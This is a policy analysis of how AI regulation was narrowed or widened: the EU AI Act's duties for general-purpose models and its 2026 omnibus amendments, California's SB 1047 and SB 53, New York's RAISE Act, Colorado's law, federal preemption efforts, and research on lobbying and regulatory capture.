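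France, Germany and Italy still did not support this approach as the ambassadors prepared to meet on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models*. The Council and Parliament nevertheless reached a deal on the night of 8 December that kept the tiers.

The three governments got part of what they wanted. The documentation duties in the final Act resemble their model cards, and a developer can follow a code of practice to show that it complies. The governments also got a kind of grace period, because the Commission could not fine model developers until August 2026, a year after the duties began. But that date was fixed in advance and did not depend on a finding of repeated breaches.

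The adopted Act is broader than the Spanish draft in some ways and narrower in others. Negotiators widened the upper tier by lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. They also extended the duty to assess systemic risks to those that stem from a model's "development", a word that appears in Article 55, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, but not in the Spanish draft. However, they limited the duty to evaluate models to the upper tier. Having 10,000 business users no longer puts a model in that tier automatically, and is now one of several criteria that the Commission weighs.

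### Which of Parliament's duties survived

The table shows what happened to each duty in Article 28b in the Spanish draft of 28 November and in the adopted Act. The "upper tier" means models with systemic risk.

| Parliament's duty, June 2023 | Spanish draft, November 2023 | Adopted Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy | Upper tier, systemic risks | Upper tier, systemic risks | Survived for the upper tier only |
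| Test the model extensively, with methods such as evaluation by independent experts | All models, without the experts | Upper tier, including adversarial testing | Survived for the upper tier only |
| Achieve appropriate cybersecurity | Upper tier | Upper tier | Survived for the upper tier only |
| Use only data under proper governance, and check it for bias | Describe the data | Describe the data and any bias checks | Vanished, except as something to document |
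| Reduce energy use and log consumption | Left as a question | State known or estimated consumption | Vanished, except as something to document |
| Write technical documentation and instructions | All models | All models, with an open-source exemption | Survived for most models |
| Run a quality management system | None | None | Vanished |
| Register the model in an EU database | Public list of the upper tier | Public list of the upper tier | Vanished |
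| Guard against generating illegal content (generative AI) | None | None | Vanished |
| Summarise copyrighted training data (generative AI) | All training content, all models | All training content, all models | Survived and widened |

Several requirements to fix a problem became requirements to document it. Under Parliament's text, a developer that found its training data badly biased had to deal with the bias before using the data. Under the adopted Act, a developer below the upper tier has to record what data it used and any methods it had for detecting bias, and it can state that it had none. Similarly, Parliament wanted developers to use less energy, but the Act requires them to document how much they used. That requirement is still broader than the Spanish presidency's proposal to cover energy only in codes for the upper tier. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the consolidated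 text as of July 2026, also lets the Commission set common methods for measuring and calculating such figures.

The copyright summary is the exception, because its scope grew. Parliament would have required it only for generative AI and only for copyrighted data, according to Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, which also covers the registration duty. The adopted version covers all training content and every general-purpose model, including open-source ones. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a one-page chart, also lists duties that Article 28b lacked. All developers need a policy for complying with copyright law, many based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, and those in the upper tier must report serious incidents.

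### The 10^25 presumption

The upper tier legally covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51 has the Commission presume that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but the legal test is still capability.

A developer that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but if the Commission rejects its arguments, the upper-tier duties apply. A model trained with only 6 × 10^24 operations is not presumed to pose systemic risk, but if it is unusually capable, the Commission can still place it in the upper tier on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can also change the threshold by secondary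 legislation, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* notes. The Treasury's 2024 compute thresholds for investment lack this flexibility. An investor in a company whose model just exceeds 10^25 operations can argue that the model is harmless only by asking for a national interest exemption.

This makes it harder to avoid the rule by stopping at 9.9 × 10^24. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, also counts computing used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. Recitals guide interpretation but aren't binding, so this safeguard is about as firm as the Treasury's remarks on combined models in its preamble. The presumption also weakens over time, because the most advanced models improve while the threshold stays the same. The developer of a model just over 10^25 can therefore argue more and more strongly that its model is no longer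 among the most advanced.

### Open-source models

Parliament's Article 28b applied equally to open-source models. Microsoft (2023) asked negotiators for lighter requirements on open models without commercial deployment, and for "appropriate" documentation instead of Parliament's "extensive". A negotiating draft of 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), exempted openly published models from the Act except for the upper-tier duties and two or three others, some of which were still in square brackets. One bracketed duty has the same letter as the copyright policy in the adopted article, so negotiators were probably still arguing about copyright two days before the deal.

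The adopted exemption is narrower than the draft's would have been if the bracketed duties had been dropped. It applies if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and if the developer publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Such a developer does not have to write documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but it still needs the copyright policy and the public summary. The exemption does not apply in the upper tier. A company that gives away a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations therefore has mainly those two duties, while one that gives away a model trained with 2 × 10^25 has all of them.

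The exemption from documentation seems largely corrective, since anyone can inspect a published model. But the weights do not show how the developer tested the model or where the data came from, and regulators lose the right to ask for a written account of either.

### How the verdict changes with the baseline

A company that sells access to a chatbot model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would have had no duties as a model developer under the 2021 proposal, and every duty in the table under Parliament's text. Under the adopted Act, it must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The three governments' paper proposed little beyond a model card, so the Act is broader even for this company, and much broader for a company with a model above the threshold.

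Commentators have therefore reached opposite conclusions without disagreeing about the text. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* objects that "over-reaching has been preferred to a limited legislative scope" and raises concerns about years of litigation. Someone who starts from Article 28b of Parliament's text would make the opposite complaint. Parliament's text is the best single baseline because it is the earliest version with full operative clauses on models, and compared with it, the duties narrowed a great deal.

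It is harder to say whether the narrowing was harmful, because that depends on the aim of the rules. Parliament's stated aims included protecting fundamental rights, and a model of modest size can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a huge one. For that aim, limiting the duty to reduce risks to the upper tier left much of the danger uncovered. If the aim is to prevent disasters that only the most capable models make possible, the change mostly dropped models the duty was not meant for, provided that training compute tracks capability well enough.

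### The Code of Practice, the guidelines and enforcement

The Act describes the duties in a few lines each, and the Commission had independent experts turn them into a Code of Practice. The experts produced drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 and the final Code in July 2025. By the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code's parts followed the Act's tiers. The transparency part applied to all models outside the open-source exemption, the copyright part to all models, and the parts on risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance only to the upper tier.

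Large-scale discrimination is one example of how the scope changed between drafts. The first draft named it as one of six systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research and manipulation. The second draft kept it as illegal discrimination. The third moved it from the list that every signatory had to assess to a list of risks for possible consideration. The final Code names four risks that signatories must always assess, and discrimination is not among them. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so the Code can still cover discrimination for a particular model if its developer concludes that the risk is systemic.

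This change is defensible under the Act's definition, because a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and discrimination isn't. But Parliament had addressed discrimination in a duty that covered every model. Negotiators moved that duty to the upper tier, and the experts then found that discrimination did not belong there, which left no model developer with a firm duty to reduce it. Neither step looks drastic on its own, and comparing the Act with Parliament's text would reveal only the first.

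Signing the Code is voluntary. Anthropic signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 settled who counts as a developer of a general-purpose model. As a rule of thumb, a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Parliament's text had placed some duties on anyone who specialised a foundation model into a generative system. The Commission's reading spares thousands of small firms these duties, which is probably a sensible correction for most of them, although a determined firm could remove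 a model's safeguards with far less than a third of the original computing.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. How much it can do with these powers depends partly on the staff of its AI Office.

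The rules faced an early test in spring 2026, before those powers began. Anthropic had decided not to release its Mythos model for fear that people would use it to exploit software vulnerabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that the company briefed the Commission on the model's cyber risks, which it had committed to address by signing the Code. The newsletter also summarises an argument by Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain that the Act covers these risks throughout a model's life cycle, including pre-training, the first main stage of training. He thinks this gives the AI Office a legal basis for some oversight if the company plans to deploy the model in the EU.

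That condition matters for developers that do not release their strongest models. The Act's duties generally begin when a developer places a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says a model can also count as being on the market if the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal use that affects nobody's rights is exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act would probably still not cover a laboratory that uses an unreleased model only inside its American offices.

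### The 2026 amending law

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, chiefly to postpone the high-risk rules. Talks between the Council and Parliament failed on 28 April 2026. Parliament's centre-right, backed by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted machinery and medical devices to follow their own safety laws instead of the AI Act. The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2026) records "near unanimous opposition" among governments. Most governments were now defending the broader text, which Parliament had defended against several governments in 2023.

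Before the next meeting, the Council's presidency offered governments further concessions to choose from. One was a mechanism to switch off high-risk requirements wherever a product law already gives equal protection, and another would move machinery out of the main list of affected products. The negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May, and the final text contains both concessions. Medical devices stayed on the list. After the formal votes in June, the EU published the law on 24 July, and it took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

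The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the rules by 16 months for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and by a year for AI in regulated products. The delay has a lasting effect because the Act exempts products already on the market. A company that sells even one unit of a hiring system before December 2027 can keep selling that design to private employers indefinitely without meeting the requirements, as long as it makes no significant change. The original Act had the same clause with an earlier cut-off, so the postponement exempts another 16 months of new designs, a much longer window than the 66 days the Treasury gave investors.

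The law made some smaller cuts too:

- Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, where the original Act required measures to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- Companies that declare a listed system not to be high-risk have less to enter in the EU database.
- Generative systems already on the market by August 2026 got four more months, until 2 December, to mark their output as artificial. The negotiators had discussed six.
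- Machinery makers will follow requirements that the Commission must write into the machinery law by August 2028. That only changes which law applies, if the Commission delivers them on time.

The additions were substantial. From 2 December 2026 the Act bans "nudifier" apps and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A general image generator breaks the ban if users can easily and repeatedly produce such material and its maker has no reasonable safeguards. Parliament's 2023 duty to guard against illegal content has returned for these two kinds of content, but as a ban on systems. The AI Office also gained sole authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover or income. Some of this authority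 came from national regulators, so the change widens enforcement only if the AI Office is more active than they would have been.

The National Law Review notes that the duties on general-purpose models kept their timetable. The law changed one paragraph in Articles 51 to 56. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by implementing act and make it valid across the EU. It can only publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The legislators reasoned that codes have limited legal effect anyway. The Commission might have used the old power to give the Code more weight, including for companies that refused to sign it. Article 53 still refers to an "approved code of practice", although the procedure for approving one is gone.

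The 2023 argument for sparing models depended on strong rules for their uses, and the omnibus delayed those rules. Suppose a firm builds a hiring tool on a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations. The model's developer has to describe its bias checks but has no duty under the Act to reduce bias. The tool's maker has no such duty until December 2027, or later if it started selling the design before then. Equality and data protection law still apply, but neither requires the detailed checks on training data that the high-risk rules will.

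## What was cut from California's SB 1047, and what did later state laws keep?

Senator Scott Wiener of California started from the idea that the largest AI models should carry the heaviest duties, which negotiators in Brussels had agreed on only after long bargaining. On 7 February 2024 he introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which put duties on developers of very large models and left ordinary AI products alone. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May. An Assembly committee's analysis, published by the California Legislature that June, describes the targeted models as so advanced that none was yet known to exist.

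The version the Senate passed still had the broad definition of a covered model, the exemption for models judged safe, the perjury clause and the new regulator. Measuring the cuts from that version or from the introduced text therefore gives much the same result. Almost all the large changes came in the Assembly, which printed versions on 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August.

| Clause | Introduced, February 2024 | Final text, August 2024 | When it changed |
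|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | 5 June |
| Heavily fine-tuned copy | Main duties stay with the original developer | New developer takes them on above 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million | 5 June, 20 June, August |
| Model judged safe | Exempt from most duties | No exemption | Optional by 16 April, gone on 20 June |
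| Starting to train | Barred while an unreasonable risk remained | Allowed, with precautions | 20 June |
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" | August |
| Certificates | Penalty of perjury | Signed statement, no perjury clause | August |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division | Existing agency and a nine-member board | 20 June, August |
| Main civil penalty | No harm needed | Harm, theft or imminent risk needed | August |
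| Full shutdown | All copies in a person's possession | Copies the developer controls | 5 June, 20 June, August |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Yearly from 2026 | 20 June, 3 July, August |

### Which models the bill covered

The bill's first text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", and any model that should perform about as well on standard benchmarks. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, describes "in 2024" as a leftover that Wiener had agreed to remove. By 16 April the year was back, more usefully, as a performance baseline, and the bill covered a model if its developer could expect it to match what 10^26 operations would have achieved in 2024.

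Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so this clause would have lowered the effective threshold over time. If the computing needed for a given level of performance halved every year, a 2026 model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 operations would have been as capable as the 2024 reference model, and the bill would have covered it.

The 5 June version removed the clause and added a cost test, which excluded any model whose computing cost $100 million or less at average cloud prices. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, Wiener argued that the bill should concentrate on well-resourced developers of the most powerful models. In later versions, a state agency could reset the compute figure but not the $100 million floor, which only the legislature could remove.

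This narrowing excluded some of the models the bill was aimed at. The bill's findings name weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks as the danger, and a smaller model that performs as well as a larger one is about as useful for either. But the old clause was hard to apply, because a developer had to predict benchmark results before training to know whether the law applied, whereas anyone can calculate a computing budget.

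The bill's coverage of fine-tuning grew before it narrowed. Under the introduced text, a company could have taken an open model, spent $200 million on further training, and still left the main duties with the original developer. On 5 June the legislature amended the bill so that a model no longer counted as a copy once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the original computing. On 20 June it replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. The August amendments added that the fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, the senior policy counsel of one of the bill's sponsors, explains that no agency could change that dollar figure and that only a person's own fine-tuning would count.

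As with the $100 million test, the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning could have become the binding limit if computing got cheaper. At 20 cents per 10^18 operations, for instance, it would have raised the effective fine-tuning threshold from 3 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 operations.

The August wording also seems to contain a drafting error. The bill made the original developer responsible for "covered model derivatives", including copies that other people had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. The California Legislature's final text applies the $10 million test to that clause as well. Read literally, the bill treated a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 as neither a covered model nor a derivative. That would matter because removing a model's safeguards can be cheap. A court might have closed the gap, since other clauses required developers to plan for dangerous modifications, and Calvin describes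 the change only as relief for people who do a little fine-tuning.

### The exemption and the ban on training

The first text required developers to assess, before training, whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. One such capability was making it much easier to kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon. The assessment had to allow for a safety margin and for later modifications. One accepted ground was that the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model already known to be harmless. Developers that could make this finding and certified it to the state were exempt from most duties, including the main precautions. The rest had to take those precautions and test again after training.

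The legislature softened this procedure before abolishing it. The March version protected a developer that made an error in good faith, reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model. By 16 April the finding was optional and had been renamed the "limited duty exemption". The 5 June version replaced the stricter standard of excluding the possibility of a hazardous capability with "reasonable assurance" that the model had none.

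The 20 June rewrite widened the bill by removing the exemption, so every developer of a covered model now had every duty. The committee staff presented this as a way to strengthen the text. But the rewrite also narrowed a ban that had been in the bill since February. Previously, a developer could not begin training while there was an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, would use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a catastrophe. After the rewrite, the ban applied only to using or releasing a finished model.

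For someone who worries about stolen models, or about a model that acts against its developer before release, this was one of the largest cuts to the bill. It attracted less notice than the August changes, perhaps because it came in a package of amendments that staff could fairly say strengthened the bill. There is a decent case for the cut, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and the Attorney General would have had to prove what the model was going to be able to do.

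### Care, perjury and penalties

The amendments Wiener announced on August 15 changed how a court would judge a developer's safety protocol, its written plan for testing and controlling a model. Earlier versions required the protocol to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe. The June text added that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The August text required "reasonable care", which Calvin calls the most common standard in existing tort liability (liability for civil wrongs).

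The two standards differ when the tests are inconclusive. If a developer tests whether its model can help make a pathogen and specialists disagree about the results, the developer cannot honestly claim assurance, but it might show that it did everything a careful developer would do. The final bill also allowed courts to compare the developer's protocol with those of similar developers, so the standard could have weakened if they all became less careful.

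Senate Judiciary Committee staff note that California already makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. The new wording therefore added little to a developer's liability once harm had occurred. The bill added more through the written protocol, the audits and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. That ban stayed in the bill and applied regardless of how careful the developer had been.

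The perjury clause frightened individual engineers and executives. The introduced text required developers to certify under penalty of perjury that a model qualified for the exemption, and by April the same penalty applied to the annual certificate of compliance. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* quotes a letter warning that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". That overstates the risk, since perjury in California requires a wilful statement that the speaker knows to be false. The August text replaced the certificate with a statement to the Attorney General, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. According to Calvin, existing law on filing false documents with a public agency would still have applied. The change probably made little legal difference but had a larger effect on who would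 agree to sign.

The change to penalties was more serious. Throughout the spring and early summer, the bill would have let the state seek a penalty for a violation that had hurt nobody. The 3 July version allowed up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The August text kept the percentages but limited them to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

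Under the bill's July text, a company that spent $200 million on computing and then skipped the tests in its own protocol would have faced a penalty of up to $20 million as soon as an auditor found out. The August text allowed that penalty only if the omission led to harm or an imminent threat. A penalty that applies only then does less to prevent a catastrophe, particularly if the damage exceeds what the company can pay.

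The state kept some power to act early. Under the July text, a court could order changes to a model only if it had already caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The August text allowed injunctions without that condition, though it no longer listed deletion and shutdown as possible orders. Calvin says the aim was to match existing California law, under which a court grants an injunction only against a wrongful act that threatens irreparable injury. So the Attorney General could still have asked a judge to stop a dangerous release, but could no longer have fined a company simply for ignoring the rules.

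### Shutdown duties and the regulator

Every version of SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down. The introduced definition covered all copies and derivatives on any computer in a person's possession, which alarmed publishers of open models because they cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded. The 5 June version excluded models obtained under a standard public licence. Later versions simplified this limit, and the last covered only training runs, models and derivatives under the developer's control. It also required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

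This change looks corrective, since the old wording required something an open-model developer could not do. It leaves the state without a remedy if an open model turns out to be dangerous, but no definition of shutdown could have recalled the copies. Only the ban on release could have prevented that.

Wiener first planned to enforce the bill through a new Frontier Model Division inside the Department of Technology. It would have reviewed certificates, accredited auditors, charged fees and issued guidance, and developers would have had to implement all applicable guidance. The 20 June version moved the Division to the Government Operations Agency under a five-member board, and required developers only to consider the guidance. In August the bill dropped the Division, but according to Calvin the agency kept three of its jobs: updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating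 auditors. The board grew to nine members, with seats for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety.

### What the amendments added

The requirements for outside audits grew the most as the bill was amended. The introduced text mentioned audits only as something to arrange "as appropriate", and included a scheme to accredit auditors. The 20 June version required a certificate from an accredited auditor before release, starting in 2028. The 3 July version replaced this with a yearly audit and dropped accreditation. The August text moved the start forward to January 2026, provided for binding rules for auditors and let the state penalise auditors who knowingly misstated their findings. The agency had until January 2027 to write those rules, so the first year's audits would have followed only general good practice.

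The August text also widened the ban on unsafe models from commercial or public use to any use not exclusively related to training the model, evaluating it or complying with the law. A laboratory that kept a dangerous model in-house and used it to write its own software would have broken the final ban but not the July one. Calvin's otherwise quite thorough summary omits this change.

Other additions were smaller. Developers had to publish redacted protocols and audit reports instead of only sending them to the regulator. The legislature extended whistleblower protection to employees who report dangers from models that the bill did not cover. In August, it limited an exception for harms involving public information to information that an ordinary person could reasonably find. Calvin gives the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into a recipe for a weapon, and the bill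 would still have attributed the resulting harm to the model.

The August text also dropped a duty to publish uniform prices and exempted work for the federal government where a contract strictly conflicted with the bill. Identity checks by operators of large computing clusters stayed in the bill from the first version to the last with modest edits, although the final text capped operators' penalties at $50,000 for a first violation.

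### How the two sides read the August amendments

Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, reported that the amended bill would give the state less power over AI companies. Wiener told Zeff that the amendments had "addressed the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry". He denied giving the industry everything it wanted (Fortune, 2024).

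SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics* quotes Dane Grace, a manager at a cybersecurity company, who called the bill "a complete piece of theater" that would penalise small firms. That complaint fits the text poorly, because the bill imposed developers' duties only on firms that spent more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning. Small firms could have suffered indirectly if large developers had stopped publishing open models for fear of liability, which is a better argument but harder to check.

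Zeff's headline is right about enforcement, since the perjury clause, the Division and most penalties that could apply before harm occurred were all cut within a week. Wiener could fairly answer that the bill still banned unsafe release and that audits would begin two years earlier. The cuts and additions were roughly equal in number, but the cuts reduced the state's power to compel compliance, while most of the additions gave it information. Information helps only if someone can act on it, so the August amendments narrowed the bill overall.

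### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He wrote in his veto message that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used its system in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, also identifies the choice of covered models as the veto's main concern. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that Newsom accepted that the risks were real.

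The veto message therefore criticises the bill as too narrow and too broad. These complaints can both be true, since a size threshold can miss a dangerous small model and cover a harmless use of a large one. The clause on equivalent performance, which the legislature deleted in June, would have partly addressed the first complaint by covering some smaller models. But no version of SB 1047 covered a specialised model that is poor at general tasks and very good at designing toxins. The deleted clause would have missed such a model because its benchmarks measured general ability.

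California's next law kept the same 10^26 threshold and reduced the duties, although Newsom's veto message, taken literally, implied a broader law with duties for small models in dangerous fields. This makes it hard to believe that the threshold alone caused the veto, but Newsom may have accepted a flawed threshold once the duties attached to it were lighter.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom asked a group of academics to study the question, and their June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener had introduced his second bill, SB 53, in January 2025 with only whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that had also been in SB 1047. In July, he added requirements to publish safety information. The final bill was broader than the version he introduced but much narrower than SB 1047. Newsom signed it on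 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, 2025 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26, counting later fine-tuning | Over 10^26 and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 |
| Who has the main duties | Every developer of such a model | Developers with yearly revenue over $500 million | Developers that have spent over $100 million training such models | Developers with yearly revenue over $500 million |
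| Ban on unsafe models | Release and most internal use | None | Release | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of compute cost, then 30 percent, after harm or imminent risk | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | Vetoed | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

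SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework even if nobody is hurt, which SB 1047's final text did not allow. The weakness is that developers write their own frameworks. SB 1047 would have barred a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of helping terrorists build a weapon, whatever the company's protocol said. Under SB 53, the company must describe its tests and safeguards, but it can lawfully release the model if it meets its own conditions.

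The penalties are also small for the companies concerned. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.01 percent for one earning $10 billion. The June version of the RAISE Act would have allowed $10 million for a first violation. SB 1047 would have allowed up to $20 million for a model with $200 million of computing, but only after harm or an imminent threat.

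SB 53 uses the same revenue test as the amended RAISE Act, so it has the same gap for companies that spend heavily before they earn much. A start-up that earns $50 million a year and spends $300 million on a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had every duty under SB 1047 and New York's June text. Under SB 53, it must publish a shorter report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious incidents, but it does not need a framework.

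SB 53 keeps a small part of SB 1047's rule on internal use. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state therefore learns the developer's opinion of an unreleased model's dangers, but the Act gives it no power to stop the model's use. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have kept an audit requirement, starting in 2030, but the legislature removed it before the final vote. SB 53 also has no shutdown duty and does not require operators of computing clusters to check their customers. A federal proposal for similar checks by cloud companies never became final.

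The ban on release that New York dropped was the provision in the three successor texts closest to SB 1047's central rule. The same agreement lowered the penalties and delayed the law's start date, but it also created an office for AI oversight inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which the June text had lacked. California had removed a specialised regulator of this kind from SB 1047.

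### Colorado, and narrowing after enactment

Foley & Lardner says many consider Colorado's SB 205 the first comprehensive AI law in the United States. It required developers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide on jobs, loans or housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They could not agree on a revision, so in an August 2025 special session they postponed the start to 30 June 2026 and left the law's duties unchanged. They entered the 2026 session still looking for a lighter replacement. California's legislators narrowed a similar bill earlier in the process. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, reported in 2024 that they had amended AB 2930, a bill on automated decisions, to cover only employment, dropping finance, health care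 and housing.

### Federal attempts to override the states

A state law can also lose its force without being amended, because a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. SB 1047 included a clause under which it would not apply where federal law pre-empted it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision that July. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, but failed.

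President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, eight days before Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. It also threatened some states' broadband funding and cited Colorado's law as an example of the problem. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so overriding one requires a court ruling or an act of Congress. The order can still lead legislatures to narrow their laws for fear of a lawsuit or the loss of a grant, and those changes would appear in the states' own amendments.

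SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, less than a month from now. Both are easier to defend in court than SB 1047 would have been in one respect, because they mostly require disclosure and do not forbid releasing a model. Developers could still argue that forced disclosure violates their freedom of speech. Congress would face fewer limits than a court and could replace both laws with a federal standard. Whether that narrowed or widened the controls would depend on what the standard required and whether it applied in the 48 states that have neither law.

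## How much of the narrowing does lobbying explain?

Lobbying accounts for some of the narrowing, but it is a poor explanation for much of it. The clearest case is California's SB 1047, whose author publicly credited the AI developer Anthropic with some of the August 2024 amendments. In Brussels, companies got part of what they asked for, but some governments wanted the same things for their own reasons. Nvidia's campaign against US chip controls coincided with trade talks that added pressure to loosen them. Industry mostly did not get what it wanted on the Treasury's main compute thresholds for AI investment.

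### What would count as proof

Showing that lobbying narrowed a control requires a documented request, a later change that matches it, and some reason to think officials would not have made the change anyway. Public files often contain the request and the change, but evidence of what officials would otherwise have done is much rarer, and most claims about lobbying don't include it.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter points out in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) that several generations of studies found that agency decisions correlated with the industry's wishes, but few could show that capture caused the correlation. Officials might have been representing a legitimate constituency, or the industry and the public might have wanted the same thing. The Regulatory Review's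 *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* notes that a policy can also favour an industry because officials were lazy, shortsighted or incompetent.

Engstrom (2013) argues that nobody can diagnose regulatory capture without first deciding what the public interest required. Influence is easier to test, because that only requires checking whether a lobbyist's request changed the rule's text.

It is hard to tell whether lobbying caused a change, because agencies revise so much between proposal and final rule. Andrew Leahey, writing on the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Notice & Comment* blog, reports that only one-third of proposed obligations survive. Suppose an agency rewrites half of its proposed obligations for its own reasons, and half of those rewrites happen to suit a certain company. If the company asks for relief on 20 obligations, it will get relief on five without having influenced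 anyone, and it could truthfully report all five to its members or shareholders.

Accounts from the losing side of a rulemaking need the same caution. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) uses 41 US Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents to argue that people who don't get what they want from a rule are more likely to call the process captured.

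### What studies of comments have found

The best-known evidence that business has special influence is two decades old. Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 US rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business commenters influenced the content of the final rules, and that business had more influence where it supplied a larger share of the comments. Yackee (2006), in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, separately studied 40 rules and 1,444 comments and found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention. If the same holds today, companies should find it harder to influence a rule on AI chips, which Congress watches closely, than an obscure one.

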